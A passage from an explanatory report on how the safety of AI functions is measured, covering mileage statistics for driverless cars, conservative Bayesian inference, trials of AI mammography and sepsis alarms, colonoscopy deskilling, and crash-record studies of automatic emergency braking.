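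Retraining can raise the overall risk even when it improves the learned software. Suppose a car's driving software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles, and a separate safety monitor catches 95 of them. After retraining, the software makes only 20 errors, but they are subtler and the monitor catches only 10, so the number it misses doubles from 5 to 10. Moving the car to another city can have a similar effect without any change to the software, because the streets there produce a different mix of demands on the monitor.

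In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) agreed with Koopman that the assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best-case check. If a developer's mileage is too small to support a safety claim even assuming nothing changes, the developer can't defend the claim by pointing out that the software keeps changing.

### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

The zero-failure formula uses only the test result. But people have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road, and Bayesian inference can include that reason. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior distribution, and the assessor updates them with the test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details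 of the prior.

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal". Many prior distributions fit such a statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test, so that no unstated assumption can make the result too optimistic.

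Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that they have succeeded. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where the car is unacceptable but only barely, and so hardest to catch. After n miles without a death:

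confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence, 0.9, ε is the death rate the developers aim for, and p is the human rate. Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With a prior confidence of only 10%, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in test miles comes almost entirely from the prior. A car no better than human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, so a car a hundred times safer is only about twice as likely to do so. A death-free test therefore moves the odds that the car is the safer kind from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, or from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90% could come from simulations, the record of similar systems and the verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. Still, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement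 on human drivers is a strong assumption, and a regulator who doesn't share it has no reason to accept 69 million miles as enough.

The method becomes stricter than the alternatives once a death occurs. To support a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles, while Bayesian calculations with two standard priors require about 1 billion.

### When the new version is "no worse" than the last

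Zhao and colleagues also asked what happens when the developer replaces the software after those 69 million miles, or takes the car to a new city. The assessor has some confidence that the change has made the car no less safe. To reach 95% confidence in the same limit, the new version needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
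| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt about the change adds 19 million miles of failure-free testing. With 80% confidence in the change, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, which looks absurd. This happens because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version directly, but can only infer confidence in the new one from the old. If the 10% doubt about the old version and the 20% doubt about the change apply to different cases, the assessor starts with only 70% confidence in the new version.

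Good experience with the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one, as *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains. Suppose 80% of new systems are at least as safe as the old systems they replace. If the old system turns out to be exceptionally safe, it may well be one of the 20% that are safer than their replacements.

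The problem disappears if the assessor can argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. In their example, engineers add an independent safety monitor to a system, so the new system fails only on demands that the old one would also have failed on. Even so, before the new version has driven at all, confidence in it can't exceed confidence in the improvement.

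Retraining a network gives no such guarantee, since the new network may fail on demands that the old one handled. The argument for adding a monitor is also incomplete, because it covers only failures to act, and a second device that can brake the car adds false activations of its own.

### Hours for false activations, demands for misses

False activations happen during ordinary operation, so testers have to measure exposure to them in hours or miles. A forklift that works for 1,000 hours with nobody in its path has 1,000 hours of exposure to false activations, such as stopping for a shadow. For a rate of λ false activations per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT), which leads to the same rule as before, T ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

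The forklift safety case allowed false stops to injure at most 2 people per million hours. Showing this directly would take 1.5 million hours without an injury. But if at most 2% of false stops hurt somebody, the limit amounts to 100 false stops per million hours, and the maker can test the two parts separately. About 30,000 hours of ordinary work without a false stop would support the limit of 100. About 150 staged sudden stops without an injury would support the 2%. (Each part has a 5% chance of error, so the maker can be only 90% sure of the two together unless both tests are longer.)

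A test for missed demands is too short to set a useful limit on false stops. Staging 300 demands takes 25 hours, and even if no false stops occur in that time, the test can only support an upper limit of 120,000 per million hours. Ordinary operation is equally poor at revealing misses. In the busy warehouse, where 10 people per million hours would get hurt without the function, 30,000 hours contain on average 0.3 injuries for it to prevent.

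A single accuracy figure can hide both false alarms and missed dangers. For a detector that makes ten decisions a second, one false alarm per million decisions means a false stop about every 28 hours, or 36,000 per million hours. And if only one decision in ten million concerns a real danger, a detector that never reacted would be right 99.99999% of the time.

Salako and Muhammad found that pooling misses and false alarms can make even a conservative calculation dangerously optimistic. In one of their examples, software makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who treats the two kinds of failure separately then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who pools them. If the evidence allows for the possibility that acceptable software would never make the kind of error observed, no number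 of further correct decisions is enough.

### Whether anyone can prove safety before release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", at least where deaths and injuries are concerned. Aviation faced the same problem earlier. Showing that a system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of high-quality development practices for software instead of requiring such a demonstration. Much of that evidence is unavailable for machine learning.

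Bishop and colleagues propose that the developer show that the system will probably get through the next stage without an accident, which is a more modest claim than a very low failure rate for all time. The allowable length of that stage depends on the accident-free operation so far and the confidence beforehand that the system has no dangerous design fault.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Length of next stage, as a multiple of operation so far (95% confidence of no accident) |
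|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |

With 82% initial confidence, the developer can double the total operating hours at each stage. A developer with 1,000 accident-free truck-hours can approve another 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000, reaching about a million hours after ten doublings. The chance of an accident across all these stages is at most 18%, the initial doubt.

The multiples refer to operating time, not calendar time, so a growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for 24 months, and the prior confidence of 92% then allows 600 further vehicle-months. If the maker then adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the allowance lasts more than 15 months.

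The calculation behind staged release assumes that the system and the mix of demands stay the same, and a single accident destroys all confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that a substantial chance of having no dangerous fault is plausible for a mining truck with a simple safety monitor, but not for a car in city traffic, where the method helps only in the early period. The early claims are also far weaker than a comparison with human drivers would require. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers have a 99.9% chance of driving 1,000 miles without one, so a 95% chance of doing the same would not show that risk had fallen. Staged release still limits how much harm a bad system can do before somebody notices.

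The comparison can rely more on less severe outcomes, which happen more often and so need fewer test miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would show the same for reported crashes. Showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, compared with 11 billion for deaths. Relying on events milder than crashes has its dangers, though, and Zhao and colleagues argue that developers should not base safety claims on a fall in the number of times that human drivers take over from the software.

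Crash counts also leave out how deadly the crashes are. Human drivers in the US have about one death for every 174 reported crashes, so driverless cars that crashed half as often would still kill more people if there were more than one death for every 87 of their crashes.

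## Clinical trials and hospital studies of AI screening and alarms

Harm is far more common in hospitals than at airlines or nuclear plants, so researchers can measure more directly how an AI function affects it. They can use the function for some patients and not for others, and count how many in each group come to harm.

If patients are assigned to groups at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, which matters little with enough patients. Any later difference comes from the AI function and its consequences. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may get antibiotics to one patient in time but lead to unnecessary antibiotics for another. It may also interrupt a nurse during another task, or lead a doctor to check less often because they expect the alarm to go off. Tests on stored patient records don't show these effects. Researchers who run a randomised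 trial don't have to identify them, because the results already include the patients affected.

The risk ratio is the harm in the group with the AI divided by the harm in the baseline group without it. As with real mid-air collisions, researchers usually can't split this ratio into unresolved and induced risk. The ratio also covers only the kinds of harm they chose to count.

### MASAI: replacing one of two readers

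Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden's breast-screening programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could replace one of them for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result.

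Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
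| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the top row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports a 44% cut in reading workload. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false positive, and radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

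The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Because it counts missed cancers, this rate is the natural measure of harm when a programme removes a layer of checking.

### What "non-inferior" means

Under the trial's protocol, the AI arrangement would count as non-inferior if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The measured ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the arrangement met this criterion.

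This result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The trial had only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, and a gap of 11 can easily arise by chance. Double reading left 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. The best estimate with AI is 155, but the data are consistent with anything from about 114 to 208.

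Whether a 20% margin is acceptable is a judgement about values. It would allow up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women to save radiologists' time. That would be unacceptable for a device added only to improve safety, but it is more reasonable when the purpose is to save scarce labour. Even if interval cancers rose by the full margin, a programme might prevent more deaths overall if it used the time to screen more women, but not if it simply employed fewer radiologists.

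The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it is a form of induced harm because the woman may have unnecessary surgery. The false-positive rate doesn't include overdiagnosis, since the cancer is real, and overdiagnosis increases sensitivity. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

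The expert panel sees a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection of dangerous cancers would produce this pattern, but so could detection of slow-growing ones. The interval cancers are more informative. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). These counts are small, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as description, but they are consistent with a benefit.

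### How accurate sepsis alarms are

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hospitals have installed alarms that calculate each patient's risk from electronic records. The most widely used in the United States comes from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays.

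Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a patient safety publication, the alarm caught 33% of these cases and went off for 18% of all patients. In 1,000 stays, there would be about 70 cases of sepsis. The alarm would catch about 23 of them, miss about 47, and also go off for nearly 160 patients who don't have sepsis.

Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The time of onset also matters, because an alarm that goes off after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be correct without helping the patient.

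Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version beat the first at all four. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis or went on to develop it.

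Even the 60% figure overstates the share of cases the alarm catches at some hospitals. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition within their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model can't give a reliable score without one. Wong and colleagues left these patients out. If they count as missed, the alarm catches about 42% of cases there.

### Lower mortality without random assignment

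Accuracy studies can't show whether an alarm reduces deaths, because that also depends on how people respond to it. They may ignore an accurate alarm, and a poor one may still prompt a useful second look. Two well-known studies of other systems reported lower mortality, but neither assigned patients at random.

One study examined TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alarm had identified before they received antibiotics. Mortality was lower among patients whose alarm a clinician had confirmed.

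Comparing patients by how staff responded to an alarm can make the alarm appear to save lives when it has no effect. Suppose such an alarm goes off for 1,000 septic patients. Half have clear symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. Clinicians confirm the alarm for 80% of the patients with clear symptoms and 40% of those with confusing ones. Then 13.3% of the confirmed patients die, compared with 17.5% of the rest. Researchers can adjust for differences between the groups, but only if those differences were recorded.

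In the other study, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues compared time periods to evaluate COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses in two San Diego emergency departments to possible sepsis. They concluded that it lowered the death rate among septic patients by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 fewer deaths in five months.

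In the 705 days before the alarm, 10.3% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 9.5% in the 145 days after, a fall of 0.8 points. The estimated benefit is 1.9 points because a statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alarm. The prediction may be right, since the later period ran from December to April and the model allowed for seasons, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

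An alarm can change who counts as septic. The usual research definition requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If alarms prompt these orders for milder cases, counting those patients lowers the death rate of the septic group without anyone having been saved. In San Diego, the number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, possibly just because of winter. Boussina and colleagues found no significant difference in how ill the patients were before and after the alarm was introduced, which makes it less likely that the alarm added many milder cases.

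A British study shows how much a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) studied three hospital groups that had introduced sepsis screening, two with rule-based software and one on paper. To avoid relying on changing definitions of sepsis, they followed everyone with a serious bacterial infection. The odds of death were lower afterwards in all three groups, but once the researchers adjusted for existing trends and the mix of patients, a clear effect remained in only one, where the odds were 17% lower. In a fourth group, which introduced electronic records with no sepsis tool, the adjusted odds of death rose by 27%. Other changes at a hospital can evidently affect mortality as much as a sepsis alarm might.

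### Randomised trials of alarms

Few researchers have tested AI alarms in randomised trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured effects on care or patients as well as accuracy, and only one of those was randomised. In that trial, in Thailand, the alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but cut the median time to antibiotics by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

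A randomised trial in a single emergency department used Epic's first model, which had performed poorly in Michigan. The hospital also sent the warning to a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital with the warnings, and 22.5 without them. A weak alarm can apparently help if somebody is ready to act on it. But the trial can't separate the alarm's effect from the pharmacist's, and its results leave out patients without sepsis who set off the alarm.

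Alarms for general deterioration have better evidence on deaths. CONCERN calculates an hourly risk score from nurses' records, including how often they check on a patient. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues compared groups of patients whose care teams saw the score with groups whose teams did not, in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Over 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of dying at any given moment in hospital was 35.6% lower with the score, according to a summary by Liu. The score is based on signs of nurses' concern, which it shares with the whole team, so it could lose its value if nurses began to wait for it before checking on a patient.

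In another trial, AI read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of death. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that the trial, which had 15,965 patients, met its primary outcome.

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alarm tested a simple rule rather than AI. The alarm went off when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) switched it on in 45 Saudi wards, five at a time, in random order. Before that, the alarm ran silently in each ward. This design, called a stepped wedge, suits hospitals that eventually want the alarm in every ward. However, observations with the alarm mostly come later than those without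 it, so other changes over time can distort the comparison.

The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and a great deal changed in that time. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died with the alarm and 3.1% without it. The benefit appears only after adjustment for time and ward, when the risk of death was 15% lower with the alarm. The adjustment is reasonable, because 11.8% of patients in the alarm group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others.

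The trial also measured harm the alarm may have caused. The adjusted results correspond to about 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but roughly 7 more patients per 1,000 starting dialysis or similar treatment and 1 or 2 more with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. Some patients may have needed dialysis only because they survived, though 5 extra survivors can't account for all 7 extra cases. The mortality figure already includes any deaths the alarm caused, but nonfatal harm has to be added separately, and someone has to decide how it compares with a death.

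*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports the newest result, from a randomised trial of a language model that checks sepsis care against a guideline and gives doctors feedback. Compliance with the guideline was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without, but Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant effect on 30-day mortality. With 301 patients, the trial was very unlikely to detect one. At 10% mortality, each group would have about 15 deaths, and preventing a fifth of those in the feedback group would make a difference of three.

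### Alarm fatigue

Staff who hear many false alarms become slower to respond to all alarms, including true ones. This effect, called alarm fatigue, can make a more sensitive alarm less useful. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases and nurses act on 90% of its warnings, so that 54% of cases get a response. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the alarm might catch 80% of cases but go off three times as often, and nurses might act on only 60% of the warnings. The share of cases that get a response would then fall to 48%, even though the change would look like an improvement in a test on stored records.

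With Epic's second model, staff still have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours. This reduces interruptions but not the share of alerts that are false, and staff get no new alert if the patient gets worse during those hours.

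COMPOSER's developers tried to design the software to avoid this problem. When a patient's data look unlike anything in the training data, it labels the case indeterminate and raises no alarm. This cut false alarms by 75% in earlier work, but it means a septic patient with unusual data gets no warning. In San Diego, each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month and closed only 5.9% without acknowledging them. Responses stayed steady throughout the five-month study, though that may be too short a time to see them decline. Boussina and colleagues also collected no data on harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

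A randomised trial includes the effect of alarm fatigue if it runs long enough. It can still underestimate that fatigue at a hospital that already uses a dozen other alarms.

### When detection without AI gets worse

People may also do worse when the AI is off than they did before it was introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The study covered four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out polyps on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

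Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried on The Hospitalist's website, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

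If they are right, even a randomised trial can use the wrong baseline. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on and 22.4% with it off, so the AI seems to add 2.9 points. But detection with the AI on was 3.1 points lower than before anyone had AI, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. The same distortion could affect any trial in which the same staff work in both groups.

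The low detection rate with AI on is also a reason to doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, so it should have made up for much of any decline. Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 may also have contributed. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

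Experts quoted in The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* also cautioned that the study was observational and covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors. Detection rates fell most at centres where they had started high, which can happen by chance if the first period was unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

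Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in attention is more plausible than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this idea. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and in the other, mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, to show how detection changes among doctors who have not become used to it.

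### Failures, versions and hospitals outside the trial

Even a trial as large as MASAI provides little evidence about rare failures. About 53,000 women were in the AI group. If a dangerous fault never occurred among them, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of about one in 17,700 women, assuming the fault affects each woman independently. A fault that affected a whole clinic at once would be more worrying. For example, the software might score every image from a new X-ray machine too low. Every woman screened there would then have only one reader until somebody noticed, whereas the same fault would have no effect under double reading.

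Software also changes before trials finish. MASAI began in 2021 with version 1.7 of its software and published its final result in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share was about the same, 44.5% and 45.0%. The update would send more of the cancers that screening can detect to a second reader, but there is no sign that it would catch more of the cancers radiologists miss. A comparison on old images also can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores.

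Results from one hospital may not hold at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second model, Wong and colleagues had to set the alarm threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The first model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Those are the hospitals where a good alarm could prevent the most harm. Similarly, MASAI's result applies to programmes where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Where only one does, AI would be added to that reading instead of replacing a second one, and the baseline would be a single radiologist without AI.

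A hospital can run a new alarm silently before switching it on, as the Saudi wards did, and compare its warnings with what happens to patients. This is harder once staff rely on an alarm. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both of Epic's models silently at the same time, but the four health systems depended on the alarms for patient care and could not turn them off.

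## Crash records of cars with automatic emergency braking

Carmakers don't decide at random which buyers get a safety function, so road researchers rarely have a randomized trial like MASAI. Instead, they compare police crash records of cars with and without the function. For automatic emergency braking, these records now cover millions of crashes, so chance is a minor problem, but deciding what to compare is much harder.

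### How the car decides to brake

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a 2023 proposal by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes automatic emergency braking as a set of sensors and subsystems that detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver has not done so. Typically, a camera, often together with a radar, detects vehicles and people ahead. Software tracks each one and estimates the time to collision by dividing its distance by the speed at which the gap is closing. As that time gets shorter, the car first warns the driver, then brakes by itself or adds force if the driver is braking too weakly.

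Machine learning mostly does the first step, recognising vehicles and people in the camera image. The later steps are usually ordinary calculations with limits that engineers set. Crash records can't separate the effects of these steps, so they measure the whole function, including the warning.

The limit on time to collision determines how many demands the function misses and how often it brakes needlessly. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with brakes that slow it by a metres per second every second, can stop just in time if it starts braking when the time to collision is v ÷ 2a. With hard braking on a dry road (a = 8) and brakes that act at once, this gives:

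| Speed | Latest time to collision | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.8 seconds | 11 metres |
| 45 mph | 1.3 seconds | 25 metres |
| 90 mph | 2.5 seconds | 101 metres |

If engineers set the car to brake when a collision is 0.8 seconds away, a car travelling at 45 mph still hits the obstacle at about 27 mph. If they set it to brake at 2.5 seconds, the car stops well short of the obstacle, but it also brakes for vehicles that were about to turn off and obstacles that the driver was about to steer round. The problem gets worse at higher speeds because the car must start braking earlier, when more can still change and the object appears smaller in the image. Engineers face a similar choice when they set the confidence level at which the software treats an object as real.

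### Comparing two kinds of crash

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool data. MITRE, which produced the early TCAS estimates, runs the partnership. For the PARTS paper *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched the vehicles' identification numbers to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023, and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in those reports.

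Police reports don't record how far each car had driven, so a simple count of crashes would mislead. PARTS therefore used quasi-induced exposure, which compares a crash type that the function should prevent with a control type that it should not affect. Emergency braking should stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but it should not change how often the car is hit from behind. Cars that are on the road more are hit from behind more often, so the number of these crashes can stand in for the missing mileage.

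| | Ran into the car ahead | Hit from behind | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, which would mean 58% fewer crashes into the car ahead. PARTS published a lower figure, 49%, because its statistical model also adjusts for differences in drivers, roads, weather and vehicles. The 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50% accounts only for chance. The model's adjustments moved the estimate by nine percentage points, so errors in them could easily matter more than chance.

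One adjustment accounts for the age of the cars. Newer cars crash less for many reasons, and PARTS had almost no cars without emergency braking from model year 2020 onwards to use for comparison. It therefore measured how crash patterns changed between model years 2015 and 2019 among cars without the function, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it. On that assumption, the function has improved, with the reduction in crashes rising from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

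Insurers' researchers have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020 and found that emergency braking cut rear-end crash rates by 43% for pickup trucks, according to FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. PARTS also found a smaller benefit for full-size pickups than for other vehicles.

These percentages measure the reduction in particular types of crash, not in the overall risk of driving. Only about 583,000 of the 7.7 million vehicles in the PARTS records, or 8%, were counted in the calculation as having hit the car ahead. Halving a crash type of that size lowers a car's total crashes by several percent.

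### Injuries, pedestrians and darkness

PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), sorted crashes by the worst injury police recorded for anyone involved. It compared each group with all crashes in which a car was hit from behind, whatever the injuries, because those crashes were used only to estimate time on the road.

| Reduction with the function (95% confidence interval) | Crashes into the car ahead | Crashes into pedestrians, cyclists and similar |
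|---|---|---|
| All crashes studied | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

(The first row for pedestrians covers only crashes with a possible or definite injury, because milder ones often go unreported.)

Braking that comes too late to avoid a crash can still make it milder, which may explain why the reduction is larger for moderate injuries than for all crashes. The reduction is smaller for the worst injuries, and PARTS suggests that many of those crashes involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle. There were too few deaths for a separate estimate.

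The pedestrian result is much weaker than it looks in the table. In the January 2025 study, 4,168 cars with pedestrian braking had hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, and 290,485 had been hit from behind. For cars without it, the counts were 12,883 and 660,072. The raw counts give a 26% reduction, which the adjustments shrink to 9%. Because the adjustments remove two thirds of the apparent effect, a modest error in them could eliminate the rest or double it. Being hit from behind is also a less suitable control for pedestrian crashes, because it can happen on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians or cyclists.

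Darkness, bad weather, wet roads and bends all reduce the benefit for crashes into other cars. For pedestrians, PARTS detected no difference between day and night, but it had data on few crashes and used a strict statistical test, so it could have missed a large difference. In preliminary track tests that NHTSA reported in November 2026, model year 2025 vehicles had difficulty consistently avoiding contact in low light and at high speed.

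The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), examines such conditions differently, by comparing the share of cars with a given function across kinds of crash. If 30% of the cars that hit pedestrians by day had pedestrian braking and 40% of those that did so at night, the function would seem less effective at night. This comparison needs no control crash, but the same difference would appear if people with newer cars drove more at night. It also gives no estimate of the function's overall benefit.

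Emergency braking prevented fewer crashes into motorcycles, buses and lorries than into passenger vehicles. One possible reason is that detectors are best at recognizing the vehicles that appear most often in their training data, but PARTS had few crashes into motorcycles, buses and lorries to study and couldn't establish the cause.

### Who buys the cars

Using a control crash corrects for how much people drive, but only partly for how they drive. Suppose that people who pay extra for emergency braking are careful drivers who, even without it, would hit the car ahead 10% less often than other drivers, but are hit from behind just as often. Where other drivers would hit the car ahead 100 times, these drivers would do so 90 times without emergency braking and 51 times with it, so the function would have reduced these crashes by 43% rather than 49%. PARTS adjusted for drivers' age and sex and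 for alcohol and distraction, as far as police recorded them, but could not adjust for caution because nobody records it.

The bias from differences between buyers shrinks as emergency braking becomes standard, since careless buyers then get it too. But cars without it disappear at the same time, so later estimates depend on the assumed trend across model years and are more exposed to other differences between the cars.

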